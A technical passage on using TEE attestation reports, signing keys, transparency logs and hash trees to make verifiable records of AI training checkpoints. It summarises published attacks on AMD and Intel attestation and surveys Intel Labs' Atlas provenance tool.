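Barker and Barker forbid this kind of key update in US federal systems because a thief who gets one key can calculate all the later ones. A forward-secure scheme protects only the earlier keys. A builder who has to follow their rule could instead generate 1,440 independent private keys at the start, which take up only 46 kB, and erase each one after use. A thief would still get all the unused keys, so the protection is the same, but the program has to keep more secrets out of swap files and crash dumps.

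Both versions require the builder to choose the maximum number of checkpoints in advance, and a run that exceeds it needs a new tree and a new report. Both also depend on erasure that the verifier can't check directly. Anyone who copied the starting seed on day 1 can compute every key in the run.

After a crash, the new guest should create a new tree instead of recovering the old seed from sealed storage. If the program sealed its seeds, the host could keep the sealed copy from day 1 and give it to a later guest. An attacker who took over that guest could then sign for any checkpoint in the run.

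## What a verifier can conclude from an old report

An attestation report doesn't reflect anything people learn about the hardware after the report is signed. A verifier who opens a checkpoint's evidence a year later may find that the firmware had a serious flaw throughout the run, or that researchers have since extracted a key from the same model of processor. How much of the evidence is still useful depends mostly on the order of events.

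### Five moments on one timeline

Five moments matter:

1. The hardware makes the report.
2. The guest signs the checkpoint statement, or requests a report over it.
3. Somebody becomes able to exploit a flaw.
4. The flaw becomes public.
5. The verifier checks the evidence.

In the attest-once design, the report may be 30 days older than the last signature. In the report-per-checkpoint design, the report and the signature are created at nearly the same time. The verifier usually knows exactly when a flaw was disclosed, but almost never knows when somebody could first have exploited it.

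A flaw can be known to some people long before it is published. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a way to forge attestation on recent AMD server processors. The researchers told AMD on 26 September 2025 and published on 12 May 2026. Most verifiers did not know about the flaw during the 228 days in between.

A different AMD flaw took years to exploit, as far as anyone knows. AMD briefly acknowledged it in 2021, without technical details. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the first working exploit they know of. A verifier can't tell whether somebody else developed one in between.

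A verifier therefore has to distinguish whether the guest was sound when it signed the checkpoint from whether the vendor considers the platform sound today. Vendors publish status data about the platform's current state because most customers want to know whether they can safely send secrets to a machine now.

The two answers can differ in either direction. A guest that ran on flawed firmware may never have been attacked and may have trained the model exactly as its code specifies, even though the vendor now lists that firmware as out of date. A forged report can also pass verification. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a practitioner's overview, notes that the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel quote with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at Intel's highest status, "UpToDate".

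### What attackers have extracted or forged

Physical attacks on server processors became cheap in 2025. According to Intel, two attacks published that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, can both compromise secrets that SGX protects, including attestation keys. WireTap reads encrypted memory traffic, and Battering RAM can also change protected memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this work to newer memory and to TDX. They built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted the Intel-certified platform key from machines with "UpToDate" status, which let them sign any TDX report without running a guest.

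They also got past NVIDIA's attestation by presenting another computer's GPU evidence as their own, and ran GPU workloads with no protection. Putting the GPU report's hash in the CPU's report data doesn't prevent this, because whoever forges the CPU report also chooses its report data.

The same team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a running SEV-SNP guest on AMD's newest processors. If a training program signs checkpoints with OpenSSL, its attested key could be extracted the same way.

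Other attacks need only control of the host's software, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand. Giersfeld and colleagues forged attestation on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and enabled debug mode in a guest that should not have allowed it. Both attacks worked every time. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) could read and write a guest's memory and forge its reports. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) broke the integrity of a running SEV-SNP guest.

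Shen and Qin's attack may do the most lasting damage to old evidence. It extracts the secret seed from which a third-generation EPYC processor, known as Milan, derives its attestation keys. In outline, the processor computes a chain of seeds, one for each firmware version from 255 down to 0:

seed[v − 1] = H(seed[v])

Firmware at version 20 can compute the seeds for versions 0 to 19 but not for version 21, because nobody can reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as newer firmware. But an attacker who has the seed at the top of the chain can compute all the others and sign reports for any version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet. That seed is fixed in the chip, so updating the firmware doesn't replace it.

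The vendors have responded mainly according to whether an attack needs physical access:

- Intel doesn't plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It says an optional memory-integrity mode on newer Xeons gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position unchanged, which is that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption on current processors with a microcode update.
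- AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gives the same answer about another physical attack in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.
- AMD did fix one firmware flaw that needed physical access, in December 2025, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a bit in the report's platform information that goes with the fix.
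- AMD accepted BreakFAST as in scope and issued an advisory. It has also released mitigations for the flaw in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, which appears to be the one behind StackWarp.

These responses are consistent with the vendors' published threat models, but they leave a gap for checkpoint evidence, because the operator whose claims the verifier wants to check often has physical access to the server. Intel advises anyone who relies on a report to understand the physical protection of the platform behind it. An old report from a server in the operator's own building is weaker evidence than one from a large cloud provider's data centre, even if every field in the two reports matches.

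### Four failures and what survives each

Suppose an intruder takes over the guest's software at noon on day 12 of the running example, just after checkpoint 552. From then on he controls what the program hashes. He can sign false statements with the attested key or ask the hardware for reports over them, so neither design gives a verifier reason to trust the remaining 888 checkpoints.

New reports do little to reveal an attacker who breaks in after launch, because they repeat the measurement taken at launch. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) points out that a nonce forces a new signature but doesn't make the other facts in the report new.

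The intruder can also falsify the first 552 checkpoints. For example, on day 12 he can write a false statement for checkpoint 300 and get a signature or a genuine report for it. The earlier checkpoints are safe only if someone outside the guest had a record of their statements before the break-in.

A thief can also steal the attested key during the run without changing the software, as TEE.fail did with OpenSSL's keys. He can then use his own computer to sign a false statement for any of the 1,440 checkpoints. This attack doesn't work against the report-per-checkpoint design, which has no attested key to steal. Kolga and Albers (2026) warn of the same weakness in attested web connections, where an exploit in the running guest can steal the private key from its memory.

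That advantage is smaller on Intel machines, where the equipment that reads a guest's memory can also extract the platform attestation key. A thief with physical access can then forge reports directly. TEE.fail didn't extract that key on AMD machines.

If the key survives the run, for example in a backup or a paused guest, somebody may steal it months later and use it for backdating, which means signing a false statement that appears to come from the original job. The chain of hashes doesn't stop this, because the thief can replace statement 700 and then sign new versions of statements 701 to 1,440. The resulting chain is complete and passes every check.

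However, someone who steals the signing key can't make a forged chain end in the same hash as the real one. If the job posted the hash of its final statement to a transparency log on day 30, that one entry protects the whole run from backdating with a key stolen on day 31 or later. Under the report-per-checkpoint design, a backdater must control another guest running the approved image, and on AMD a verifier will be able to detect that guest by its report ID.

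Neither design protects against an attacker who extracts a platform attestation key. He can sign a report containing any measurement, so he can attest a signing key he made on a laptop or the digest of a checkpoint he trained elsewhere. The report-per-checkpoint design requires him to forge 1,440 reports instead of one, but each additional report requires only another signature.

A flaw that lets the host forge reports without extracting a key is slightly less serious, because the forger needs a machine with the flawed firmware and normally can't sign as a later version. The verifier can therefore suspect only reports from the affected TCB versions. A forger who has the Milan seed can sign as any version, and one who has a platform key from an "UpToDate" Intel machine doesn't need an old version.

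Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors that are known to be in secure places. If the verifier fixes the list of accepted processors before training, an outsider can't use a key from a cheap second-hand server. The operator may still have extracted the key from a listed processor, perhaps before installing it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asks whether an audit and a physical seal can establish that a processor's key was safe before the sealing. A seal can't show what happened to the processor before it was sealed.

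| Failure | Attest-once design | Report-per-checkpoint design | What an outside record can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder controls the guest from day 12 | Later checkpoints fail; earlier ones are in doubt | Almost the same, but the intruder must request false reports while he controls a guest | Checkpoints recorded before the break-in |
| Thief copies the attested key on day 12 | All 1,440 checkpoints are in doubt | All survive | Checkpoints recorded before the theft |
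| Thief gets the key after the run and backdates | All 1,440 are in doubt | All survive | The whole run, if the log has its final hash |
| Somebody extracts a platform attestation key | All fail | All fail | Evidence recorded before the extraction |

### Dating the evidence

A record made by an outsider helps in every row of the table, so a verifier needs to know how to date evidence.

An unpredictable public value in a checkpoint statement shows the earliest time the guest could have completed the statement. Several organisations run a service called drand, which publishes a signed random value every few seconds, numbered so that anyone can work out when it appeared. If a statement contains the value from 13:59, the guest can't have completed it before 13:59. A verifier's nonce serves the same purpose, but a user can check the drand value years later without trusting an auditor's notes.

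A transparency log gives the latest time. So does a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time. With one value before and one after,

time of public value ≤ time of statement ≤ time of log entry

The job can get useful dates without logging every statement, because each statement contains the hash of the one before it. The program makes checkpoint 700 at 14:00 on day 15. If the job logs one hash a day, at midnight, that day's entry contains the hash of statement 720, which leads back through the chain to statement 700. The verifier knows that the program wrote statement 700 between 13:59 and midnight. Logging every hour would narrow this to one hour.

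A log entry dates only the contents it covers. In the attest-once design, the program should log the report at the start, as well as logging the statements. In the report-per-checkpoint design, logging a statement's hash doesn't show that a report for it existed, so the program should log the report's hash too.

#### Epoch markers

Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Epoch Markers*, propose a standard format for epoch identifiers, in an Internet-Draft that may still change. The distributor, called the Epoch Bell, signs each marker it sends out. The draft is written mainly for verifiers who check evidence soon after the guest produces it, and some of its marker types are much less useful in an archive:

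- A marker with a signed time is the best choice. A user can read the date and check the Bell's signature for as long as the Bell's public key is available.
- A random "tick" contains no date, so a later user needs the Bell's records of when it was sent.
- A counter shows the order of events but not when they happened.
- An "epoclet" contains a time and fits in 64 bytes, the usual size of the report data. But a secret shared by a group of servers authenticates it, so only somebody with that secret can check it.

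Timestamp tokens normally contain the hash of the document they date, so a marker that uses a standard token could mislead a builder. In the draft, the Bell requests the token over a fixed phrase, "EPOCH_BELL", so the token marks a moment but doesn't show that the guest's report existed then. The job still needs a log entry or a separate timestamp to establish the latest time at which the report could have been made.

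The guest should hash the whole signed marker into its evidence, because anyone can predict a future date or counter value, but only the Bell can produce the marker's signature.

An attacker can delay or replay markers. If the host delays a marker for an hour, the guest's new report contains an hour-old marker. The report was still made after that marker, so the earliest time it could have been made remains correct but is an hour less precise.

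Replay is the bigger danger for old evidence. Markers are public and reusable, so a forger can save one from March and put it in a report he makes in October, which then appears to date from March. A verifier who has only the marker can't detect this, because the marker doesn't limit how late the report could have been made.

Delay can also mislead an auditor who is checking a running job, but in a different way. The draft warns that a machine can make evidence while it is in a good state and release it later in the same epoch. Suppose each epoch lasts an hour, the guest makes a report at 12:01, and an intruder breaks in at 12:10. If the host delivers the report at 12:50, the auditor will accept it as current. Shorter epochs reduce the problem, but the auditor may then reject honest reports that arrive late. The draft suggests adding the auditor's own nonce next to the marker, so that each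 exchange has a value that has not been used before.

All of this depends on the Bell. Anyone who steals its signing key can make markers for any date. This risk is lower with public values from a service run jointly by several organisations, and a cautious builder can include values from two independent services.

### When the vendor's data has changed

The vendor's rating of a TCB version gets worse over time, but the report can't change. Intel publishes a signed list that gives each version a status such as "UpToDate", "OutOfDate" or "Revoked" and names the advisories that apply to it. Intel normally expects verifiers to replace their copy of the list about once a month.

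If a verifier insists on today's minimum version, he will eventually reject every honest old job. If he uses only the list from the time of the run, he ignores everything people have learned since. He should use both:

1. Find the earliest and latest times for the report.
2. Check the report with the certificates and the list that applied then. If it would have failed on the day, reject it.
3. Look up the same TCB version in the newest list, and read the advisories about it.
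4. For each flaw, decide which of the four failures it allows. A flaw that only lets the host crash a guest doesn't affect old evidence.
5. Compare the flaw's disclosure date with the latest time for the evidence.

If the evidence was in a log before the flaw was announced, the verifier can rule out forgery by anyone who learned of the flaw from the announcement, but not by someone who knew of it earlier. If nothing shows the latest time the evidence could have been created, the verifier has to assume that the operator could have forged it after the announcement by keeping a machine on the old firmware.

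The TCB version doesn't date the report either, since the host on an AMD machine can make updated firmware report an older version.

#### Expired and revoked certificates

The timestamp rule for retired signing keys also works for expired certificates. A verifier can accept an old report if a log or timestamp shows that it existed while the certificate was valid. Without such a record, the verifier can't rule out that someone obtained the key after the vendor stopped guarding it.

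Revocation requires more care because the reason for it matters. A standard revocation list gives the date the authority revoked each certificate. It can also give an "invalidity date", the date on which the authority knows or suspects that somebody compromised the key. Evidence logged before the invalidity date remains trustworthy if that date is correct. Without an invalidity date, the verifier has to ask the vendor what happened or treat all the evidence as doubtful.

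The newest revocation list may not be enough to check an old report. Authorities can drop a certificate from later lists once it has expired, so a user who downloads the current list in 2036 may not find the certificate for a platform key that leaked in 2027. The user needs a list issued near the certificate's expiration date. Even a complete set of lists won't include thefts that nobody reported.

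Intel plans a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a factory reset gives the machine a new identity and invalidates its old endorsements. This helps a team recover after a key theft, because quotes under the old identity no longer match a current endorsement. Honest quotes from before the reset also stop matching, so a training team should keep the endorsement that applied during the run.

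#### When the vendor no longer serves the data

Vendors sign their certificates and status lists, so a saved copy is as good as a downloaded one. If nobody saved a copy and the vendor has shut the service down, a verifier may be unable to connect an otherwise valid report to the vendor's root.

A verifier should be careful with an archive that the operator assembled. The operator could include a status list from before Intel downgraded his firmware and leave out the one from the week of the run, and both would have genuine signatures. The verifier should check that the report's date falls between the list's issue date and next-update date, and get the latest list from someone other than the operator.

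### What to archive with the checkpoint

A training team should collect the evidence while the job is running, since it may not be able to get some of it a month later. The archive should contain:

- the checkpoint's weights and the whole chain of statements, with the signatures or reports for each;
- the attested public key and the report that covers it, if the job used one;
- every nonce, public random value and epoch marker, with the signatures and public keys needed to check them;
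- proof that the log contains each entry, along with the log's signed summary of its contents;
- the certificates for every TCB version the machine used, up to the vendor's root;
- the status lists and revocation lists that applied during the run, and later ones as the vendor issues them;
- the GPU's certificates and the expected measurements for its firmware;
- the training program's source code, build tools and instructions, so that somebody can rebuild the image and get the same measurement;
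- any evidence of where the server was and who had access to it.

Most logs arrange their entries in a hash tree, so the proof for one entry in a log of a billion needs only about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. With the signed summary, a user can check that proof even after the log has shut down, but relies on having the same summary that everyone else saw.

The team can also ask an independent verifier to check the evidence during the run and sign the outcome, which Birkholz and colleagues call an attestation result. Later users then don't have to repeat the old checks with old software, but they do have to trust the verifier. The result also reflects only what was known when it was signed, so the original evidence belongs in the archive too.

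Timestamps also become less reliable with age, because the timestamping service's certificate expires and its signature algorithm may eventually weaken. An archivist can deal with this by getting a new timestamp over the whole archive, including the old timestamp, before the old one becomes unreliable. This would also protect the archive if somebody found a way to compute private keys from public ones, which would expose every platform attestation key.

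### A flaw disclosed 60 days after the job

Suppose the job in the running example ran on a server with an AMD EPYC 9334 from 11 February to 13 March 2026. Giersfeld and colleagues confirmed BreakFAST on that processor model and published it on 12 May, 60 days after the job ended. Suppose also that the server's firmware had the flaw during the run and that AMD's fix raised the TCB version. In October, a customer wants to know whether the approved program trained the final checkpoint.

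If the job used the attest-once design and kept no outside record, the customer can conclude very little. The report's signature is valid and its measurement is correct, but an operator with the same model of server and the old firmware could have forged the report in June to attest a new key, then used that key to sign 1,440 statements about a model he trained some other way. The customer could reject any report below AMD's new minimum version, but that would also reject the report from an honest job.

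The report-per-checkpoint design gives almost the same result. The operator would have had to forge 1,440 reports in June instead of one.

Suppose the job logged its first report on 11 February, a hash each midnight, and its final statement on 13 March. No one who learned of the flaw in May could have produced this record. The operator, or somebody who had broken into his host, could have forged it only if they already knew about the flaw during the run. The researchers had told AMD about the flaw 138 days before the job began, so the attack was possible by then.

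The customer has to judge how likely this is. A customer checking whether a supplier kept to a data licence can reasonably accept the record, because few suppliers would find such a flaw on their own and use it to hide a breach. A government checking a rival state's training run should not accept the record on that basis, because the rival may have a team that looks for such flaws.

The old guest can't provide any more evidence, but the customer can test the record by repeating parts of the training. If he has the weights for checkpoints 700 and 701 and the data that the program read between them, he can repeat that half hour of training on a machine with fixed firmware. The customer should choose which parts to repeat after the log has recorded the digests, so that the operator can't prepare only those parts.

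If a fraction f of the intervals between checkpoints are false, the chance that n random tests miss all of them is about (1 − f)^n. If 10% are false, 20 tests have a 12% chance of missing them all and take ten hours of training. The tests would probably miss a single false interval. The operator must also have kept the earlier weights, and the customer has to allow for small differences between repeated runs. An operator who knows the size of that allowance could try to hide a small change within it.

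## Combining an attested key with periodic reports

A job can sign its checkpoints with an attested key and also request new attestation reports at intervals. The benefit of these extra reports depends on what the guest puts in the report data, which can be the same public key, a new key, the root of a hash tree over recent checkpoints, or the end of the finished chain. In the running example, each of the first three options needs 30 reports at a daily interval instead of 1,440, and the last needs only one more report than the attest-once design.

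### Re-attesting the same key

Every midnight, the guest takes a nonce from an auditor, or a public random value if there is no auditor, and requests a report with

report data = SHA-256(nonce) ‖ SHA-256(public key)

The guest then signs the report with the attested key. The report shows that the guest is running, but any program can put a public key's hash in the report data without having the private key, so the signature is needed to show that somebody still holds it.

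The auditor also learns the current TCB version from each report, so if the host installs new firmware on day 15 or goes back to an old version, the next report will show it. An auditor who expects a report every midnight will notice within a day if the guest has stopped, and can distrust any signature that first appears after that.

The value in each report must not exist before its interval begins. The *Epoch Markers* draft by Birkholz and colleagues includes a list of ticks that a distributor sends all at once and guests use one at a time, so a guest could make all 30 reports on day 1. The draft's compact epoclet takes up at least 44 of the 64 bytes, which leaves too little space for the key's hash, so the guest has to hash the epoclet first.

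Re-attestation does not protect against a stolen key. If a thief copies the key on day 12 without changing the guest, the guest keeps producing genuine reports over the same public key, and the thief's signatures remain valid.

The guest can limit the damage by including a record of its current work in each report. *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) describes an enclave that orders transactions for a blockchain. Its quotes include details of the blockchain's current state, and a program on the blockchain checks those details and rejects a quote whose timestamp is too old. A training job could include the hash of its latest checkpoint statement in each report. The thief's false chain would then not match the next midnight's report.

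### A new key and a new report for each interval

The guest can also replace the key every midnight:

1. Generate a new key pair while the old key still exists.
2. Sign a handover statement with the old key. It contains the hash of the last checkpoint statement and the hash of the new public key.
3. Request a report over the new public key and the handover statement.
4. Check and store the report, then erase the old private key.
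5. Sign the next checkpoint statement with the new key.

The program should not erase the old key until it has the new report, because the host can refuse the request. If the host refuses, the program can keep using the old key and raise an alarm, but theft of that key would then expose more than one day of checkpoints.

A verifier must not accept a new key just because the old one signed the handover. A thief with the key from day 12 could sign a handover to a key on his own laptop, but he can't get a genuine report for that key unless he controls a guest with the right measurement.

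The guest should generate each key itself, as Flashbots' guests do for their connections. If a service issued the keys, as in Schambach and colleagues' EnclaveX, the guest could erase its own copy but not any copy the service kept.

With daily keys, one theft exposes at most 48 checkpoints. The time of the theft doesn't matter, because the thief can use the key to replace statements from earlier that day as well as forge later ones.

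The protection is much weaker if the intruder stays in the guest. If he breaks in at noon on day 12, he gets that day's key and every later one, which exposes 912 checkpoints, from 529 to the end of the run. The keys for the first 528 no longer exist, but he may not need them. He can generate a new key, request a report that labels it as the key for day 3, and sign false statements for that day. This is possible because the hardware doesn't check the label and the report contains no date.

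Publishing each day's report when the guest makes it prevents this, because everyone can then see which key belonged to day 3. On Intel TDX, the program can also extend a run-time register at each rotation:

RTMR[3] ← SHA384(RTMR[3] ‖ H(day number ‖ public key))

A quote for the key from day 3 must then contain the register's value on day 3, which the intruder can't restore. A job on AMD has no such register, so it needs the outside record.

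### One report over a day's checkpoints

With a hash tree, one report can cover many checkpoints, and a user can still check any of them separately. The guest signs each statement with the attested key as usual and keeps its hash. At midnight it combines the day's 48 hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until it has a single hash, the root. It then writes a batch record:

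B = (run identifier, day number, first and last checkpoint numbers, root, H(previous batch record))

and requests a report with

report data = SHA-256("batch" ‖ B) ‖ nonce

*AMD SEV-SNP* calls this the standard pattern for a commitment too large for the 64-byte field. *Kettle* uses it for software builds, where the document the report commits to includes the root of a hash tree over the build's inputs.

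#### Inclusion proofs

An inclusion proof consists of the hashes that a verifier needs to get from one statement to the root. Checkpoint 700 is the 28th of the 48 on day 15. The verifier hashes S[700] and combines the result, in order, with

- the hash of statement 699;
- the hash that covers 697 and 698;
- the hash that covers 701 to 704;
- the hash that covers 689 to 696;
- the hash that covers 673 to 688;
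- the hash that covers 705 to 720.

At each step, the checkpoint's position determines which of the two hashes goes first. If the final result matches the root in the batch record, and the report covers that record, then S[700] was in the tree. These six hashes take 192 bytes. In a tree built by the usual rules for transparency logs, the day's last 16 checkpoints need only five hashes each. In general, each statement in a batch of n needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes.

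The user doesn't need any other statement from the run, whereas following the chain from checkpoint 700 to the end would require 740 more. For the whole run, the proofs and 30 AMD reports total about 297 kB, compared with 1.7 MB for 1,440 separate reports.

The builder should hash statements and internal nodes with different prefixes, so that nobody can present an internal node as a statement. The builder should also keep the statements in training order, because sorting them would discard evidence about which checkpoint came first. *Composable Attestation* (2026), which proposes hash trees for combining evidence about the parts of an AI system, sorts the entries so that their order doesn't affect the root.

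#### Missing and substituted entries

*AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for industrial devices that report their software state to a central controller. The controller collects the reports in a hash tree and signs one record for each batch. The record contains the number of entries and the range of sequence numbers for each device, so a gap between two ranges reveals a missing report.

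In an early version of the protocol, the controller could replace report 3 from device A with some other entry and still declare that reports 1 to 5 from A were all present. The count and range would both look right. Das and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate root for each device's reports, which anyone who holds those reports can recompute. The same flaw could recur in a large training job, so if one guest collects checkpoint digests from 64 servers, its batch record should have a root for each server.

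*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a prototype that records an AI system's policy decisions and signs hash trees over them. Its tests are a useful checklist for builders because they cover trees with an odd number of entries, gaps between batches, altered statements and signatures from an attacker's key.

#### The delay before a report covers a checkpoint

The 00:30 checkpoint waits 23.5 hours for a report, and the average wait over the day is 11.75 hours. Until the report at midnight, a checkpoint has only the attested key's signature. An intruder who takes over the guest at noon can therefore replace the 24 statements already waiting, even though an honest program made them.

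After midnight, a thief who has only that day's signing key can still sign a false statement, but he can't add it to a tree whose root the hardware has already signed, so a verifier who requires an inclusion proof will reject it. Das and colleagues rely on the same effect. Their devices authenticate reports with secret keys and publish each key once a signed root commits to the corresponding report. Anyone can then use the key to check which device wrote the report, but not to change it.

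Batching saves little time at one checkpoint every half hour, because all 1,440 AMD reports take about six seconds in total. Das and colleagues cut their controller's overhead by a factor of 90, or 878 when it also had to save each report durably, but they were replacing a slow post-quantum signature and a disk write for every report. The saving is large for a job that records something every 5 seconds and also needs GPU evidence. Each daily batch would hold 17,280 records, and each proof would need 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. Collecting the evidence would take 30 round trips to the CPU and GPU, about 35 seconds in total instead of seven days.

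### A closing report before the key's destruction

When training ends, the program can ask the hardware to sign the length and the end of the chain:

C = (run identifier, H(public key), H(S[1440]), 1440)

report data = SHA-256("closing" ‖ C) ‖ nonce

The program checks and stores the closing report, then erases its private key. As with rotation, it erases the key last because the host may refuse the request for the report. If that happens, the program can at least use the key to sign a statement that the closing report is missing.

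Suppose somebody finds a copy of the key on day 40, backdates a false version of checkpoint 700 and signs a new chain from there to statement 1,440. The new chain will end in a different hash from the one in the closing report. They can't add a statement 1,441 either, because the report gives the count as 1,440.

Once the original guest no longer exists, an attacker needs a new closing report to make the false chain pass. If he starts the same image on another AMD machine and takes control of it, the new report will have a different report ID from the report that attested the key. The verifier only needs to check that the same guest attested the key and closed the chain, not when either happened. Intel TDX hardware provides no report ID, so the image has to record a random boot identifier in a run-time register before it runs anything an attacker might exploit.

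An attacker can get around this protection in three ways. First, the host could freeze the guest between the closing report and the erasure, resume it months later with a new exploit, and request another closing report from the same guest. The verifier can prevent this by also requiring a report made after the erasure. Second, an attacker who can forge hardware reports can forge the closing report too, and only a dated outside record helps against this. Third, a forger can leave out the closing report and claim that the job crashed.

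Such a claim is plausible because servers sometimes crash. If the server fails at 12:10 on day 12, the guest never requests a closing report. The verifier has a valid key and 552 signed statements, but no hardware evidence that the statements are the originals. If the job also made a batch report every midnight, the last report covers checkpoints 1 to 528, and only the final 24 are in doubt.

The new guest can partly close the old chain by putting the hash and number of S[552] in the report for its own new key. But it has only the files the host gives it, and the last few statements may be missing or forged with a stolen key.

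In the AMORT-V1 protocol, the controller keeps running when a device restarts. It publishes a record of the last sequence number it committed and the last one it saw. If the two differ, a verifier knows that some reports were lost. A training job needs an outsider to keep this record. If an auditor had received statement 552 before the crash, the record would show 528 as committed and 552 as seen, and the host couldn't pretend that the run had stopped at 540.

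A verifier should therefore require a closing report for every boot unless a later guest has resumed the chain. If a boot crashes, the verifier should treat any checkpoints after its last report as backed only by the attested key.

### One record a day, and how to choose the interval

These methods can share one report. The midnight record can contain the new public key, the root over the day's checkpoints, the hash of the last statement and a nonce. The report then shows that the guest is still running, attests the next key and covers the last 48 checkpoints. The job needs 31 reports: one at the start, 29 at the midnights in between, and one at the end that also covers the last day's batch.

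With c checkpoints per interval, the running example needs 1,440 / c reports, one stolen key exposes at most c checkpoints, and each proof has up to ⌈log₂ c⌉ hashes. Halving the interval doubles the number of reports, halves the exposure and removes one hash from each proof. The last column is based on the 1.161 seconds that Schambach and colleagues measured for CPU and GPU evidence, the slowest published figure.

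| Interval | Reports | Checkpoints exposed by one theft | Proof for each checkpoint | Longest wait for a report | Time for all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 30 | 48 | 6 hashes, 192 bytes | 23.5 hours | 35 seconds |
| 12 hours | 60 | 24 | 5 hashes, 160 bytes | 11.5 hours | 70 seconds |
| 6 hours | 120 | 12 | 4 hashes, 128 bytes | 5.5 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| 3 hours | 240 | 6 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes | 2.5 hours | 4.6 minutes |
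| 30 minutes | 1,440 | 1 | None | None | 28 minutes |

None of this overhead would matter much for a month-long job, so the builder can choose the interval based on how many checkpoints he is willing to leave in doubt after a crash or theft. A shorter interval gives the verifier more keys and reports to check and the host more chances to block a request. Six hours seems a reasonable starting point, since it leaves at most 12 checkpoints exposed and gives the verifier only 120 reports to check. At 30 minutes, the job requests a report for every checkpoint, and the key adds little except a way to sign when the host refuses a report.

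### Atlas

The best-known attempt to combine these parts for machine learning is *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, February 2025), from Intel Labs. *Atlas* is designed to record a model's whole history, from data preparation to deployment, when the work passes through companies that don't trust each other.

Each stage runs in a TDX or SEV-SNP guest with a program called the attestation client. The client hashes all of the stage's inputs and outputs. At the end of an operation, it uses a key generated in the protected environment to sign a record of these hashes and the system's state. The record also contains the hashes of the inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to its original data.

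The prototype connects to Kubeflow, an open-source tool for running machine-learning jobs. It writes its records in C2PA, a format that publishers and camera makers use to show where a picture came from. A separate service in the guest obtains the TDX attestations. The finished records go into a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which checks the signatures and attestation measurements before it accepts an entry.

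Atlas uses batching and caching mainly to save work. The client batches its attestation operations, and the verifier groups related files, keeps a record of the ones it has checked and re-examines only what has changed. The hash tree is in the log, and the paper doesn't describe putting a batch's root in a hardware report. It also doesn't explain how the TDX evidence covers the signing key. The client includes the public key in a signed token with the hardware claims, but a verifier would need to find the key's hash in the report data to rule out a substituted key.

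Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning a small language model (BERT) and a model that ranks search results. Training slowed by less than 8%, mostly because generating the records took time. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to 50% compared with their unoptimised version. They call these results preliminary and don't give absolute times or say how often the client made a record, so nobody can calculate the time added per checkpoint. An 8% slowdown would add more than two days to a 30-day run. That is far longer than 1,440 hardware reports take, which suggests that a builder who copies Atlas should look first at the record-keeping to reduce the slowdown.

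The paper also recommends full verification at critical stages and lighter checks in between, because continuously attesting every component would add too much overhead. It does not specify an interval. It leaves support for several guests training together and fuller coverage of GPUs to future work.

### What has followed Atlas

The team later released an open-source tool based on the framework. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller write in *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, the announcement for version 0.1.0, that the tool's TDX support lets users trace signatures to a specific guest and hardware platform.

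Intel Labs' *atlas-cli 0.3.0* can't bind a signing key to an attestation report. According to Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide*, users generate their own signing keys, store them as ordinary files and are responsible for protecting them. In the source code, the function that requests a report has no parameter for report data, so the caller can't bind a public key or a model's record to the report. The signer can sign a record that includes a report, but this doesn't show that the key was ever inside the guest, because anyone with a copy of a genuine report could do the same. TDX support is optional, and on a machine without TDX support the function uses a mock provider, so a verifier must reject mock reports.

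Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI* now also lists support for the OpenSSF model-signing format and for checking a record against the public Rekor log. Rekor stores only the record's hash, the signature and the certificate, so the user has to keep the record itself. Intel Labs describes the tool as unstable and not intended for production. *TDX Workload Attestation*, the library it uses for TDX functions, is also experimental.

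Hashing takes longer than any hardware report, and two of the three researchers have since worked on speeding it up. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose computing the hashes on the GPU, where the weights already are, and arranging them in a tree. After fine-tuning that changes only some layers, the program would rehash just those layers and the branches above them. They say that hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes, and claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte on a GPU. The GPU claim needs independent measurement, because just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 TB per second, the memory speed they give as typical of GPUs.

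Their design doesn't yet have hardware attestation for the GPU's work. That attestation depends on TDX Connect, an Intel specification for extending a guest's protection to devices such as GPUs. Computing the hash on the GPU can speed up a checkpoint statement, but until a builder has hardware that supports TDX Connect, the verifier needs separate evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode during the computation.
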